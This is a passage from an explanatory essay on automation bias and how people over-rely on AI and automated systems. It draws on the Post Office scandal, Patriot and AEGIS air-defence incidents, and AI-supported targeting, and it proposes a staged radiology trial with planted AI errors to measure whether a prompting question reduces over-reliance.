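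Sometimes the person who sees the error has no power to act on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, and prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters. An on-screen prompt asking the sub-postmasters to reconsider the figures would not have helped, because they already knew whether they had taken the money, and the decision to prosecute belonged to people who trusted the system.

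Rank can also discourage people from questioning AI advice. A junior analyst who questions an AI assessment that her commander has already accepted is also questioning her commander. She may do better to raise her doubts before he sees the assessment, so asking for objections only at the final briefing is too late.

Several levels of approval offer less protection than they appear to if everyone uses the same AI. Suppose each of three officers has a 50% chance of noticing a particular error. If they check it independently, it gets past all three with probability

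0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

If all three officers read the same AI summary, and it leaves out the contrary evidence, they will tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, if one officer fails, they all do, so the probability that all three fail is 50%, the same as for one officer. Pokorny's simulation examined a related problem, the spread of bias through networks. One remedy is to give at least one officer the original evidence without the summary.

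### Air defence

An organisation's rules can affect how much people rely on a machine, as two American air-defence systems show. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, while the Navy preferred its crews to decide.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating procedures. Critics also blamed the training for relying on rote drills. In some of the incidents, the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed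 the attack on a wrongly identified target.

Cognitive forcing could have helped here, for example by requiring the operator to identify the aircraft before seeing Patriot's label. But ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide, which was the Army's reason for the automatic default. The delay added by this extra step could let a missile through.

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack. It is unclear whether they disbelieved the system or misread it under stress. In either case, making them more suspicious of the system would not have helped, but a question such as "Is its altitude rising or falling?" might have.

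These documented incidents can't show which service had the better policy, because there were only a few, they happened 15 years apart, and the crews faced different threats. They do show that a remedy for over-reliance has to suit an organisation's existing habits. Sometimes an organisation is also right to insist on reliance. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch more safely.

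### AI-supported targeting

The facts are much less certain in recent wars. Israel's military has used two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports alleged that people had only seconds to decide on each target Lavender suggested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this is probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender depended on how much confidence commanders required before a strike. They say so in a footnote that relies on one newspaper investigation, so the question remains open.

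The remedy depends on the answer. If operators had only seconds, they needed more time and a reason to use it. If commanders had accepted a low level of confidence, an operator who carefully followed the rules would have approved the same targets, and the over-reliance would have been the organisation's policy rather than the operator's mistake.

American forces use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. Before 2026, one Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

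A fast system can also be accurate, so speed alone isn't evidence of over-reliance, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin don't report how often people approved wrong recommendations. But remedies are harder to introduce when an organisation adopts a system to save time and staff, because each deliberate pause reduces those savings. The Royal Australian Air Force, for example, summarises a coalition trial of AI mainly by its effect on speed, with planning taking seconds instead of minutes.

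### A trial in a working organisation

None of the experiments on cognitive forcing, adversarial questioning or alternative scenarios discussed so far tested the remedy on AI advice in live operations. The closest cases come from outside medicine and the military, and they are hard to learn from. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add more alerts and checks to its steering software and to suspend drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. If Tesla had first sent the update to randomly chosen cars, it could have compared their accidents with those of the rest. As of late 2024, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita considered the effect of these changes unclear.

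A hospital group could do better by introducing a remedy in stages. Suppose 12 radiology departments agree to add a question about the AI's advice, and the researchers draw lots to decide when each one starts:

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four departments | Usual practice | Question | Question | Question |
| Four departments | Usual practice | Usual practice | Question | Question |
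| Four departments | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Question |

Every department eventually gets the question, which makes departments easier to recruit. If the supplier improves the AI in month eight, all 12 departments get the improved version at once, so comparing departments within the same month still shows the effect of the question. The first four departments use the question for nine months, long enough to see whether people stop thinking about it.

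The researchers also need to know when the AI is wrong. If each department reads 2,000 scans a month with the AI's help, the researchers could plant a wrong recommendation in one of every 200 scans. This would barely change the error rate staff see, but would give 1,440 planted errors over the year, half of them in departments using the question. If people normally accept about half of such errors, the trial could measure the change in over-reliance to within about 5 percentage points, or perhaps 10 after allowing for similarities between people in the same department.

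Planting errors in real patients' cases is acceptable only if the errors can't cause harm. A second radiologist who knows which recommendations are false would have to check each of these cases before the report reached the patient's doctor. Staff would need to know that the trial includes planted errors, though not where they are. Knowing this could make them more careful, so over-reliance in both conditions might be lower than in normal work.

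The trial must also count how often doctors reject good advice. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans, a rise of about 0.2 percentage points in these rejections would cancel out the right answers gained from a 10-point fall in over-reliance. Detecting such a small change takes a great many cases, but an expert panel can concentrate on those where the doctor disagreed with the AI, since only those cases can include rejected good advice.

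Delay needs to be measured across the whole department as well as for each scan. A question that takes one minute to answer could lengthen the queue by days if the department is already working at its limit, and a late diagnosis can harm a patient as much as a wrong one.

Some staff will find ways round the question, so the software should record how long they spend on it and whether they paste in the same answer each time. The main comparison should still include everyone in the department, even those who skip the question, because the hospital needs to know what happens when it gives the question to all its staff, not only to those willing to answer it.

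Armed forces can plant false targets in an exercise, which they can't do in a war. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a series of 2025 experiments in which the US Air Force tested AI for battle management with Canada and Britain. Because the organisers of such an exercise know the truth about every target, researchers could add wrong recommendations and randomly assign crews to different remedies. They could repeat the exercise with the same crews months later. They could also brief a commander to press for faster decisions, but the crews would still know that a wrong decision wouldn't kill anyone.
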